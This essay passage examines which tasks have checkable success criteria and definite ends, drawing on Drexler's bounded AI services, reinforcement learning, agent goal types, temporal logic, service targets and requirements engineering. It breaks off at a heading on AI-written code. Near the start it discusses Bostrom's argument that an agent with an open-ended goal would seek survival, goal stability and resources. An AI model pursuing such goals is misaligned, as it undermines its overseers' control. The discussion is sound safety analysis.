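# Which tasks can be given clear success criteria and a definite end

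## What does it take for a task to have an end?

A task has an end if there is some point at which the work on it is over. Translating a contract ends when the text is complete and the client accepts it. Running a company has no such point, because even after a good year there is another year to run. Keeping a computer network secure and advancing a field of research have no such point either. An aim with no natural end is a standing objective.

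The difference matters for AI safety because some proposals replace one open-ended agent, a system that plans and acts in pursuit of goals, with many systems that each do a limited job and then stop. These proposals work only to the extent that the jobs can end.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, gives a book-length version of the proposal. Studies of very advanced AI had typically pictured it as a single rational agent with goals. Drexler started instead from what AI systems already did, which was, roughly, to perform tasks for someone. A service in this sense is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". An entry on LessWrong, a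 forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, makes these bounds part of the definition of an AI service.

Drexler's model case is translation. The system takes in a sentence or a book, produces text in another language, and the job is over. In the 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described such a system as a mathematical function from character strings to character strings. This limits the system's job but not what it knows. Translating a chemistry textbook well takes chemistry, and translating a novel well takes some grasp of human motives, so a translation system might come to know more about the world than any person does.

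The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent with almost any final goal about the future has reason to pursue certain intermediate goals: to go on existing, to keep its goals from changing, to become more intelligent, to improve its technology and to acquire resources. Drexler accepts the argument but points out that it applies only if the final goal concerns the future, and in effect an indefinite stretch of it. A system whose only goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from surviving until next week, and gathering resources would only slow the translation down. Developers can further weaken the incentive to pursue these intermediate goals by penalizing the system, in its training objective, for the computation it uses and for side effects that people would mind.

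A summary of the report on the same forum, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes an exception to this reasoning. An intermediate goal that helps with the task before the time limit is still worth pursuing, so a system with a day to finish a job has some reason to keep itself running for that day. A narrow subject is also not enough to limit a task. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, yet converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it. The words "best possible" leave that goal open-ended, whereas winning one particular game, on one particular computer, by this evening, is a chess task with limits.

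Drexler also counts agents as services, as long as the tasks they pursue have bounds. These include self-driving cars, which plan and act, and military systems that carry out tactics. The bad case in the talk is a learning system given the open-ended aim of maximizing money, with full access to the internet and no checks in place.

The argument then depends on whether tasks can be finished. Drexler says at one point that essentially all practical tasks have natural limits of scope and duration, or can be given them. Elsewhere, just after discussing translation, Drexler calls the range of such tasks an open question. The more cautious wording seems right, because some of the report's own examples are hard to fit to the premise. It lists computer security as a service alongside theorem proving and aircraft design, though the work of keeping computers secure never ends. Drexler divides biomedical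 research into techniques to develop, experiments to run, biological systems to model and budgets to allocate. Each of these may well finish, but biomedical research as a whole does not. Drexler also warns that unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations could bring enormous risks. The implied answer is that an ongoing objective amounts to a series of bounded tasks. That may be so, but it remains to be shown how people could make the division and what drawbacks it would have.

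*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) for neglecting foundation models, the large models that developers train once on broad data and then put to many uses. Drexler's own retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, defends the report's abstract model as a good fit with the AI that had since arrived. But he grants that he had expected specialized systems for specialized services, whereas a single general technology now translates, summarizes, converses and writes code. So the machine's limits can no longer set the limits of a job. An old translation program could not have run a shop, but a current language model can take on either job, and whether it ever stops depends on how someone has set the job up.

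### Four questions inside one word

The word "bounded" runs together four questions about a task:

- Is there a state of the world that counts as success?
- Can someone check whether that state holds?
- By when can they check it?
- What ends the work if success never comes?

If no state counts as success, there is nothing to check. Apart from that, a good answer to one question guarantees very little about the others.

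A task can have an exact test for success and still have no predictable finishing time. For example, a computer program can check a formal proof of a conjecture line by line, but nobody can say when someone will find a proof. The difficulty is partly one of principle. A program could list every possible string of symbols in order of length and test whether each one proves the conjecture. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the program will run forever, and an observer can't tell from the waiting alone which case it is. No general formula could give a safe waiting time, because running the search for that long would then be a mechanical test of whether a statement has a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that no such test exists for standard first-order logic, although many particular theorems are easy to prove.

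A state can be definite and still be hard to check. Either an intruder has access to a network or none does, but a search that finds nobody does not prove the network is clear, because a competent intruder hides. A check can, however, be usable without being formal. As Drexler points out, no one has written a formal specification of what it means to translate a language. A bilingual reader can still judge a translation.

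It may also be impossible to confirm success until long after the work is done. A roofer who promises a roof that will last thirty years finishes within weeks. The client can easily tell whether the roof leaks, but needs thirty years to confirm that it lasts that long, and has to decide whether to pay the bill well before then.

A time limit guarantees that a task will end, but not that it will succeed. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of simulated online shops, with the goal of finishing a 365-day year as rich as possible. A run stops after 4,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model together with the actions it requests. It stops earlier if the agent goes three turns without using any of its tools. Both rules apply regardless of how the shops are doing, so an agent that stops using its tools ends the run whether its business is in crisis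 or thriving.

A success criterion states what must be true for a task to count as done. A termination condition is the rule that ends work on the task, whether or not the task succeeded. A bounded task has a success criterion that someone can check and a termination condition that is sure to take effect. Drexler's phrase does not distinguish between the two, because "bounded time" may mean that the result arrives by a certain date or only that the work stops by then. A system that reaches its deadline without a result has still kept within its time and resources.

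### Episodic and continuing tasks

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has precise terms for tasks that end and tasks that don't. An episodic task is a series of separate runs, called episodes, that each end in a terminal state. The next episode starts afresh, regardless of how the last one ended. Games and trips through a maze are the usual examples. A continuing task, such as controlling an industrial process that runs day and night, has no terminal state.

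What the system tries to maximize is the expected value of its return, a single number that sums up the rewards still to come. Write R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for those rewards. If the episode ends at step n, the return is a finite sum:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The number n can vary from one episode to the next, and nobody has to know it in advance. Without a last step the sum runs into trouble. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2, which leaves no way to rank the better performance above the worse. One remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

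G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

For γ below 1 the total stays finite as long as the rewards themselves have an upper and a lower limit. A constant reward of 1 gives 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. At that rate a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.6% of what it would count for at the next step. The alternative is to drop the discount and take the average reward per step, where E stands for the expected value:

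r = the limit of E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ] / n, as n grows without bound

Neither device gives a continuing task an end. Discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards but still counts them. If we average the discounted return of a policy (a fixed way of acting) over all the situations it meets in the long run, we get r/(1 − γ), where r is the policy's average reward. This measure therefore ranks policies in the same order as average reward does, whatever the value of γ. Average reward assumes that the effects of early decisions wear off, which is not true for a company that goes bankrupt. Fan and colleagues sort today's tests of AI agents into episodic and continuing ones, and they call business a natural continuing scenario partly because it involves irreversible decisions. Their examples of episodic tests include fixing a reported software fault.

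One can treat the end of an episode mathematically as a state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward from then on, so nothing that happens after a task is finished affects the total reward. Similarly, Drexler considers bounded tasks safer because remote and long-term effects add nothing to the value of a bounded objective.

A terminal state can mark failure as well as success. Winning and losing both end a game of chess, and only the reward differs. A task can also have a terminal state that the system never reaches. Suppose a robot in a maze receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. Escaping after ten steps earns the same return as escaping after ten million, so the robot has no incentive to escape sooner and may not improve at all. A penalty of 1 for every step inside the maze creates that incentive, but only a cap on the number of steps guarantees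 that the attempt will end.

Some activities can be treated as either episodic or continuing tasks. In a standard exercise, a controller moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole hinged to it upright. A designer can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, or treat the whole exercise as one continuing task, with a penalty for each fall and a discount on later penalties. Either way, the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. In the episodic version, an attempt ends only when the controller fails, so a perfect controller would never finish. Network security is similar because it is a maintenance goal, which is to keep a condition true, rather than an achievement goal, which is to bring a state about.

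### Six tasks compared

The table sets six tasks against the four questions. "Customer losses" here means customers who leave.

| Task | Is there a state that counts as success? | Can someone check it? | By when? | What ends the work if success never comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a document | Yes: a complete and faithful text | Yes, a bilingual reader can, with some judgement | On delivery | The deadline or the budget |
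| Prove a stated theorem | Yes: a valid proof | Yes, exactly | As soon as there is a proof, on no known date | Nothing, unless someone sets a limit |
| Cut customer losses next quarter | Yes, once someone names a figure | Yes, by counting, though the cause of a fall may stay unclear | Soon after the quarter closes | The calendar |
| Run a company | No, only better and worse results | Only in part, through each period's accounts | Every period, and never for good | Nothing in the aim itself; a sale, closure or bankruptcy |
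| Keep a network secure | No final state; the condition has to go on holding | A known breach shows failure; no search proves there is none | Failure at any time, perhaps late; success never for good | Nothing in the aim itself; the shutdown of the network |
| Advance a research field | None that researchers could agree on in advance | Only in part, through the later judgement of other researchers | Often years afterwards | Nothing in the aim itself; a loss of funding or interest |

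Only the translation has a clear answer in every column. The theorem needs a limit set from outside, which makes it a bounded task that may well end in failure. Work on the company, the network and the research field also ends because of something outside it, and seldom in success. Selling a company at a good price perhaps comes closest to success, but the new owner still has to run the company.

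The customer task differs from the others because it is part of running a company. It is still vague, since losing even one fewer customer would count as a cut. Someone has to choose the size of the cut, say which earlier quarter to compare it with, and decide whether customers who return after a month count as lost. Anyone with the records can then tell, a few days into the next quarter, whether the target was met, although by then the company is already losing and winning other customers.

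## How does a goal to reach a state differ from a goal to keep one?

Programmers of software agents have to treat achievement goals and maintenance goals differently because the program needs a rule for when the agent drops a goal. Many of them use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it has adopted to reach them. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the usual rule that an agent drops an achievement goal once it has reached the state, but keeps a maintenance goal indefinitely because the condition could later stop holding.

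### How programmers write the two goals

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, write a goal to reach a state as

achieve(S, F)

where S is the success condition and F is a failure condition, which signals that the state is out of reach. One of their examples is a robot that has to bring the survivor of an air crash back to base. The robot makes a plan and checks both conditions while it carries the plan out. If S becomes true, the goal ends in success, and if F becomes true, it ends in failure. If the plan runs to its end and neither condition holds, the robot makes another plan, even though it completed every step of the last one. Completing a plan counts as success only for a different type of goal, the perform goal, such as searching a given area. That search is over when the robot has covered the area, whether or not it found anyone.

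An achieve goal has a success criterion, but it isn't guaranteed to end, because S and F might both stay false forever and the robot would go on planning. The designer can prevent this by including a deadline or a spending limit in F.

A goal to keep a condition true takes more parameters:

maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F)

- C is the condition to keep true, for example that the battery has enough charge.
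- π is a prediction mechanism, which estimates from the agent's beliefs whether C is about to fail.
- R is a recovery goal, which the agent adopts once C has failed.
- P is a preventative goal, which the agent adopts when π predicts a failure.
- S and F are the conditions that end the whole goal, in success or in failure.

Thangarajah and colleagues require R and P to be achieve goals. A maintain goal therefore has no end of its own, but it sometimes triggers a goal that does. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) describes the resulting cycle. While C holds, the goal is in a monitoring state and the agent does not act on it. When C fails, the goal becomes active until the agent restores C, then returns to monitoring. An achieve goal does not cycle this way, because once satisfied it stays satisfied.

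The success condition also plays a different part in the two goals. Telang and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who wants to keep a lawn green. The goal succeeds when the owner moves out of the house and fails if the lawn dies. Moving out ends the owner's responsibility for the lawn without improving it. So in a maintain goal, S is a termination condition, and the standard of good work is C, that the lawn is green. The lawn can meet that standard every day without bringing the goal closer to its end.

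*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) applies the scheme to a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 30% charge or more. Its recovery goal is to stop and wait until the solar cells have recharged the battery. Its preventative goal is to save energy by driving more slowly or postponing some of the science. The maintenance goal ends when the rover has explored a certain rock and a canyon. After the rover explores the rock, one of these two conditions is true, and it estimates that the maintenance goal is 50% complete. It then finds four places to study in the canyon, which makes five conditions, and the estimate drops to 20% even though the rover has undone none of its work. The percentage measures how close the maintenance goal is to ending, which depends on the rest of the mission and hardly at all on the battery.

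### Reacting and predicting

An agent with a goal to keep a condition true can wait until the condition fails and then restore it, or predict the failure and act to prevent it. Thangarajah and colleagues credit this distinction between reactive and proactive maintenance to Duff, Harland and Thangarajah's *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (2006). Most earlier work had developed only reactive maintenance.

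A purely reactive rule needs a safety margin. A rover that looks for power only once its battery is empty will never get home, so its designer has to set the condition well above empty. In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured the disadvantage of such a margin, using a Mars rover scenario from Duff and colleagues. The rover moves around a 20-by-20 grid, visits randomly chosen places, and recharges at a depot in the centre. Each move uses one unit of battery, and a full battery holds 40. The reactive rover counts its condition as violated when the charge falls to 20, which is just enough to return from the farthest corner. The proactive rover requires only more charge than it would use to get home from its current position, so it can safely run much lower near the depot.

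Every version of the rover visited all its places, and the proactive versions used less battery on average over 100 runs. The size of this advantage depended on how well the rover planned everything else. Wu and colleagues also tried a scheduler that simulates many possible orders of actions before choosing the next one. With it, even the reactive rover used less battery than the proactive rover of the older design.

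Prediction works well here because battery use follows a simple rule. It works less well for a network because the owner has no similar rule for predicting when the next attack will come. The owner then depends more on quick recovery and on margins, such as spare capacity and access rights narrower than people strictly need.

### What a finite record can settle

The difference between reaching and keeping also affects what an observer can know. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of states over time, makes this precise. Let p be a condition that is true or false at each step, and suppose the system runs for ever while the observer sees only the steps so far. The observer can confirm a statement if it is true on every possible continuation of those steps, and can refute it if it is false on every one.

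| Statement | Example | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually p | The rover reaches the canyon | Yes, as soon as p holds | No; p may still come |
| Always p | The charge never drops below 30% | No; p may still fail | Yes, as soon as p fails |
| Again and again p, without end | The rover keeps returning to its depot | No | No |

In the last row, neither a thousand returns to the depot nor a long absence proves whether there will be another return. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, models a monitor as a machine that outputs true, false or a question mark. The output never changes once it is true or false, but for "again and again p" it is always a question mark.

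Some ordinary requirements behave in the same way. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, discuss the rule that every request must eventually get an acknowledgement. Whatever the record so far, the system breaks the rule if only unanswered requests follow, and keeps it if only acknowledgements follow. A monitor for this rule would be useless, because the record so far can't show whether the system will keep the rule. A help desk that promises to answer every customer "in due course" has made a promise of this kind.

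These verdicts assume that the observer knows nothing about how the system works, but Bollig also considers observers who know something about it. If an observer knows that errors are impossible once a system enters a certain mode, then seeing it enter that mode confirms "no error ever" for a run that has had none so far. For example, a network enters such a mode when its owner switches it off for good.

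### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists had sorted statements like these long before the recent work on monitors. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave what became the standard definitions for a distinction that people who prove programs correct were already using. A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Any execution that violates the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. (This technical sense of "safety" is much narrower than the one in "AI safety".) A liveness property requires some "good thing", and no finite stretch of execution can make that good thing impossible.

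"Always p" is a safety property, while "eventually p" and "again and again p" are both liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give the example of requiring a process to keep making progress, where the good thing is an infinite collection of events. So we can't tell from the label "liveness" whether a record could ever confirm success. We have to ask whether the good thing happens at some definite point.

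Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is fully correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and does eventually stop (liveness). Amjad and colleagues have since proved the theorem another way, with a computer checking each step. The theorem is useful for specifying jobs because either half alone can be trivial to meet. A translator can avoid ever submitting a bad translation, for instance, by submitting nothing.

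Computer Things, a newsletter, makes the more general claim that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. That is true when the bad thing is something the system itself would have to do, but false for most upkeep. Batteries drain, grass dries out and attackers find new ways in even when the system does nothing, so an idle system will sooner or later violate "always p". Keeping a condition differs in this way from refraining from harm, although both have the logical form of a safety property.

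### What an agent can learn from finite experience

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which temporal-logic objectives an agent can learn, with a guarantee, from a finite record of trial and error. The standard guarantee they used is that, after a limited number of trials, the agent will with high probability have a policy whose chance of meeting the objective is close to the best possible. The number of trials may depend on the required closeness and probability and on the environment's size, but not on its transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

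They proved that a guarantee of this kind exists if and only if the objective is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that the record always settles whether the objective was met after some fixed number of steps, H. The objective "p holds for two steps" meets this condition, but "always p" and "eventually p" do not, even though a record can confirm "eventually p".

The reason is easiest to see in a small example of theirs. An agent starts in a state with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with a small probability p (here a number, not a condition) and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The other leads with the same probability to a dead end. The agent does not know which button is which. If it always presses the right one it will reach the goal with certainty, and if it always presses the wrong one it never will. Until it has seen at least one transition it can only guess,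 and in N presses the chance of seeing one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 presses, this is about 63% if p is one in a thousand, but only about 1% if p is one in a hundred thousand. No N the designer chooses is large enough for every p. The objective "never enter the dead end" has the same problem with the same two buttons.

A deadline removes the problem. If only the first 100 steps count and p is one in a million, the choice of button changes the agent's chance of success by about one in ten thousand, so a wrong guess hardly matters. If p is large enough to matter within 100 steps, the agent can discover it in a reasonable number of trials.

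The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so an agent may still do well in a particular one. Yang and colleagues also list ways around it. A designer who knows the smallest transition probability in advance can recover the guarantee. Another way is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) later showed that an agent can learn any objective whose value depends only slightly on what happens after some finite horizon. For learning, such a horizon is close enough to an end. In the familiar case of discounted reward, with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 44 steps fix the total to within 0.1.

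### Why "always" asks too much

"Always p" is also the wrong description of most upkeep, which allows for lapses that are later repaired. Telang and colleagues take maintaining a condition to mean that the responsible party prevents it from failing, or restores it if it does fail, until some agreed condition releases them. They object to earlier work that treated a promise to maintain something as a promise that it will always be so. A gardener who agrees to keep a lawn green may have to treat it after a dry week turns it brown. A borrower misses a mortgage payment and makes it up later with a penalty. An aircraft engine wears out and the manufacturer services it. Under "always p", each of them has broken the promise for good at the first lapse, and no repair can count in their favour.

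This is closer to what people mean, but the rule "whenever p fails, p later holds again" is logically equivalent to "again and again p", which no finite record can confirm or refute. A gardener whose lawn has been brown for ten years could still claim to be following the rule, because the lawn might yet be restored. Telang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no maintenance goal in their model stays in its active state indefinitely.

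A real contract has to set a deadline for repair. If the rule is "The gardener restores the lawn within three weeks", the client can identify a violation once three weeks have passed without a repair. This makes the rule a safety property again, though a more forgiving one than "always green". The client still cannot confirm that the gardener has kept the rule while the contract continues. A repair deadline doesn't help if the lawn is damaged beyond recovery, which is why the homeowner's goal has the death of the lawn as its failure condition.

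### How a time window turns keeping into reaching

For success to be confirmable also, someone has to specify how long the condition must hold. Yang and colleagues give "p holds for 100 steps" as an example of an objective with a finite horizon. If p lapses during those steps, the goal has immediately failed, and if it doesn't, success is confirmed at the hundredth step. Setting an end point turns the goal to keep p into a goal to reach, by a known date, the state in which p has held for the whole period.

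Agent programmers have ready-made patterns for ending maintenance goals. Wu and colleagues give each maintenance goal a time after which the agent drops it. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, define goals of the form "maintain this until that". In their example, an assistant program books a meeting and then keeps the participants available until it takes place, negotiating a new time if a key person drops out. A goal of this form might never end, because the event it waits for might never happen, whereas a set date always arrives. Another example in the paper is a rule against booking travel until the budget is approved, and the approval might never come.

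Companies that run online services use windows of this kind in service-level objectives, which are targets for how well a service works over a stated period. If the target is 99.9% availability over 30 days, the service can be down for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes in total, and still meet the target. Engineers call this allowance the error budget.

If the service goes down for 30 minutes on day 3 and then recovers, it has failed the goal of "always available" but can still meet the target, with 13.2 minutes of the budget left. A 20-minute outage on day 12 then brings the total to 50 minutes, so the target can no longer be met, 18 days before the window closes. Success cannot be confirmed that early. Even if the service has had no downtime all month, nobody can be sure it will meet the target until 43.2 minutes before the end, when an outage lasting the rest of the window would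 no longer exceed the budget.

The target can be checked only once people agree on what counts as down. A service that fails for one user in ten is neither fully up nor fully down. An outage at four in the morning also uses as much of the allowed downtime as one of the same length at noon, even if it affects fewer users. Counting failed requests instead of minutes fixes this, but outages in quiet hours then count for very little.

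Where one window ends and the next begins can also affect the result. An outage of 86 minutes that starts 43 minutes before one window closes falls half in that window and half in the next, and the service can meet both targets. The company could close this gap by requiring 99.9% over every possible stretch of 30 days. But that requirement has no last day, so it is again a condition to keep forever, which can be refuted but never confirmed. Fixed windows can also weaken the incentive to maintain the service. Once the service has missed its target on day 12, further downtime that month makes no difference to the result. A team with allowed downtime to spare can put off replacing a worn disk until after the window closes, since the target covers how the service ran, not the condition it is left in.

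### What a window can do for "no breach"

The goal "nobody ever breaches this network" has the form "always p". Adding a time window limits it to "nobody breaches this network in the next 30 days", and it seems the owner should be able to confirm this on day 30. This goal differs from availability in two ways.

An error budget makes little sense for irreversible harm. A service can recover from a ten-minute outage, but a company can't take back customer records that a thief has copied. The tolerable amount of such theft is zero, so a goal to prevent it must hold at every moment of the period it covers.

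The other is that the owner may not be able to see whether the condition holds. Bollig describes systems with errors that the observer cannot detect directly. In one, a run with an error looks the same forever as a run without one. In another, the error always shows eventually, but it can take any length of time, so no fixed waiting period is long enough to guarantee detection. An intruder who uses a stolen password and behaves like an employee could resemble either case. A fixed window means the owner doesn't have to watch forever, but it doesn't reveal what is already hidden in the record. The owner can check "no known breach in 30 days", but this is a weaker claim than "no breach", and the easiest way to satisfy it is to look less carefully.

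In a penetration test, the owner of a network hires specialists to try to break in, for perhaps two weeks and within an agreed scope. They are testing the claim that no attacker could get in, which is broader than the claim that nobody has. A single successful break-in refutes it. If the testers fail, they have shown only that they didn't find a way in with the methods they used, on the network as it was during those two weeks. The test is still a bounded task, because they can deliver a complete report by a fixed date whether or not they got in. How long such a search should last depends on the likely cost of the flaws not yet found, which logic alone can't determine.

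The formula for the two buttons shows that a clean report may mean little. Suppose each attempt independently has a one in ten thousand chance of exposing a certain flaw. Testers who make 1,000 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, while attackers who make 100,000 will almost certainly find it. The test also doesn't cover systems the owner kept out of scope, a software update installed the day after the testers left, or an intruder who was inside before they arrived. Customer records copied on day 29 may not turn up for sale until a year later, after the owner has signed off a dozen windows as clean.

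## How far can "done" be written down in advance?

A time window sets only when someone will check the work. Engineers who build things for clients usually have to settle early what that person will look for, because payment may depend on it, and they have several ways of writing it down.

### Fit criteria, acceptance tests and the definition of done

In *Mastering the Requirements Process* (1999), Suzanne and James Robertson ask for a fit criterion with every requirement, a measurement that lets a tester decide whether the product meets it. Nobody can test the requirement "The ticket machine must be easy to use". A fit criterion for it might be that nine out of ten first-time users buy the right ticket within 90 seconds, without help. Trying to write a fit criterion often shows that people who agreed on the requirement meant different things by it. If one manager was thinking of tourists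 and another of commuters, they will find out when they have to say who the first-time users are.

An acceptance test is a check, agreed in advance, used to decide whether the client accepts the delivered work. It describes a starting situation, an action and the result that must follow. For example, if a customer with one item in the basket pays with an expired card, the shop must refuse the payment and keep the basket. No list of such tests covers everything the product might do. A basket with two items is another case, as is a card that expires at midnight.

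The *Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) describes a popular way of organizing software teams. Its "definition of done" is a standard of quality that every addition to the product has to meet before release. One team's definition might require that a second programmer has reviewed the code, that all the automated tests pass and that the manual is up to date. Scrum teams work in sprints of a month or less, and a sprint ends on its last day whether or not the work is done. So the date is the termination condition, and the definition of done is part of the success criterion. Neither determines when the product itself is finished, and a team can keep completing additions to it for decades.

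### Hard goals and softgoals

Some aims are hard to measure even after careful thought. *Representing and Using Nonfunctional Requirements* (John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon, 1992) deals with qualities such as security, speed and ease of use, which a system has to a greater or lesser degree. Engineers now call such an aim a softgoal. A hard goal, such as "the system records every payment", is either met or not, but designers can only meet a softgoal well enough, or "satisfice" it. Mylopoulos and colleagues took that word from the economist Herbert Simon.

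Their method is to draw a graph that links each design decision to the softgoals it helps or hurts. Asking customers for a password at every payment helps security and hurts ease of use, while storing their card details does the opposite. A softgoal is satisficed if there is enough evidence for it and little against it. "Enough" is a judgement, so two competent designers can disagree about the same graph, though they can at least see which decision they disagree about. (Engineers use similar graphs for goal refinement, the division of a goal into subgoals.)

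People can turn a softgoal into a hard goal by choosing a number, as with the ticket machine. Anyone can then tell whether the work meets it, though they may still doubt that it was the right number. Alternatively, people can leave the goal soft and appoint someone to judge whether the work meets it, which gives the work an end but leaves the workers less sure of what to aim for.

### From "make checkout faster" to a test

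Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a team to make checkout faster. Saving a millisecond would literally meet the request. But if the goal is to make checkout as fast as possible, the job never ends, because almost any checkout could be faster still. The team can take five steps to turn the request into a test.

| Step | The criterion so far | What the step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Choose where the clock starts and stops | Less time between pressing "Pay" and the result | The time customers spend typing addresses and looking for the delivery charge |
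| Choose a threshold | The result comes within 2 seconds | Any value in being faster than that, and the difference between 3 seconds and 30 |
| Choose a share of payments | 95% of results come within 2 seconds | The slowest 5%, however long they take |
| Choose a place to measure | The same, timed at the shop's own servers | Delays on old phones and weak connections |
| Choose a period | The same, from 1 to 7 March | Any later slowdown, for example in the rush before Christmas |

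On 8 March, anyone with the server records can say whether the team has succeeded. But the success criterion may leave out a lot that matters. If customers spend three minutes on the forms and four seconds waiting for the payment, halving the wait saves them about 1% of their time. A shop with 20,000 payments a day can also meet the criterion while 1,000 customers a day wait a minute each. That may be tolerable if the slow payments are spread randomly, but not if they all belong to customers of one bank.

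The team could also pass in ways the owner would hate. A refusal counts as a result, so refusing doubtful payments at once would improve the figures, and so would skipping the fraud check. The owner can block both by adding that refusals and fraud must not rise above February's level, but only if someone thinks of these solutions in advance.

### Meeting the specification and missing the purpose

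The owner presumably didn't care about seconds for their own sake, but wanted more customers to complete their purchases. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson (1997), in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, set out how a purpose and a specification have to be related:

K, S ⊢ R

- R is the requirement, the condition the client wants to hold in the world.
- S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do where it meets the world.
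- K is domain knowledge, the assumptions about how the world behaves whatever the machine does.

The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. For the shop, R is that more of the customers who start to pay finish, and S is the two-second test. R follows only if K includes the assumption that customers give up because of the wait. If they give up because the delivery charge appears on the last page, the team can meet S and R will still fail. Testing the software more thoroughly won't reveal the mistake, because it is in the assumption about customers.

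Jackson gave a much more serious example in *The World and the Machine* (1995). Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so designers want it to work only on the ground. The software has to rely on sensors to determine whether the aircraft has landed. In Jackson's simplified account, S allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning, and K assumes that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in September 1993, its wheels slid on the water without turning properly. The software did what its specification required, but braking began several seconds late, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

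K can also be true at delivery and become false later. The shop's customers may change their habits by December, and then a checkout that passed every test in March no longer serves its purpose. A translator's client rarely has to worry about this, since the text will still be a good translation of the contract next year.

### Problems with no stopping rule

Zave and Jackson assume that someone can state R. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, denied this for nearly all public policy questions. They called problems such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves "tame", because the goal is clear and so is whether someone has reached it. They called policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and listed ten properties that such problems share.

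"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" argues that wicked problems, such as poverty, have no stopping rule. If poverty comes from a lack of skills, the problem lies partly in the schools, and if it comes from poor health, partly in the clinics. Each description of the problem already points to a remedy, so planners can't finish understanding it before they start solving it. They have no criterion for when they understand enough, and because the chains of cause and effect have no end, they could always do better. They stop because they run out of time, money or patience, or decide that the result is good enough.

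No test of a solution to a wicked problem is final, because a policy has consequences over a practically unlimited time, and later harm may outweigh the early benefits. Planners also can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Many groups have an interest in judging the result, but none has the power to set the rules for deciding whether it is correct. Rittel and Webber therefore thought it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame, or to tame one too early.

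### Giving a problem structure piece by piece

Simon published a more hopeful account in the same year, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). In his sense, a well-structured problem has a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution. Few problems start that way. An architect designing a house begins with a budget and some wishes. Choosing a general plan raises questions about rooms, walls and heating, which lead to smaller questions that have tests, such as whether a beam can carry the roof. The client looks at a sketch and remembers a wish nobody had mentioned. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, although nobody could have written down the criterion for the whole house at the start.

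Simon concluded that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving problems structure. He also warned that an architect who works piece by piece may neglect how the pieces affect each other, so that a later decision spoils an earlier one.

Later critics have attacked the category of wicked problems itself. John Alford and Brian Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, replace the division between wicked and tame problems with degrees of wickedness, which depend on how well people understand the problem and how far the parties involved are at odds. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the division altogether, on both philosophical and practical grounds.

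The critics seem right about the division. The checkout also had no stopping rule until the team chose one, so lacking one does not set policy apart. The search for a proof, which is a tame problem, may have no end either. Some policies do allow trial and error. A city can mark out a bus lane with paint and plastic posts, watch the traffic for six months, and then remove the lane.

The argument about who may judge holds up much better. The shop's owner can declare that two seconds is fast enough. But taxpayers, recipients and neighbours want different things from a programme against poverty, so whoever writes the criterion takes a side. A mayor can still set a target of 2,000 more people in work by June, and officials can meet it, but that won't settle whether the programme succeeded. The argument that no test is final also holds, though more for some tasks than others. Any test with a date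 leaves out what happens afterwards, which matters little for a translated contract but a great deal for a freeway.

### What automated tests miss in AI-written code

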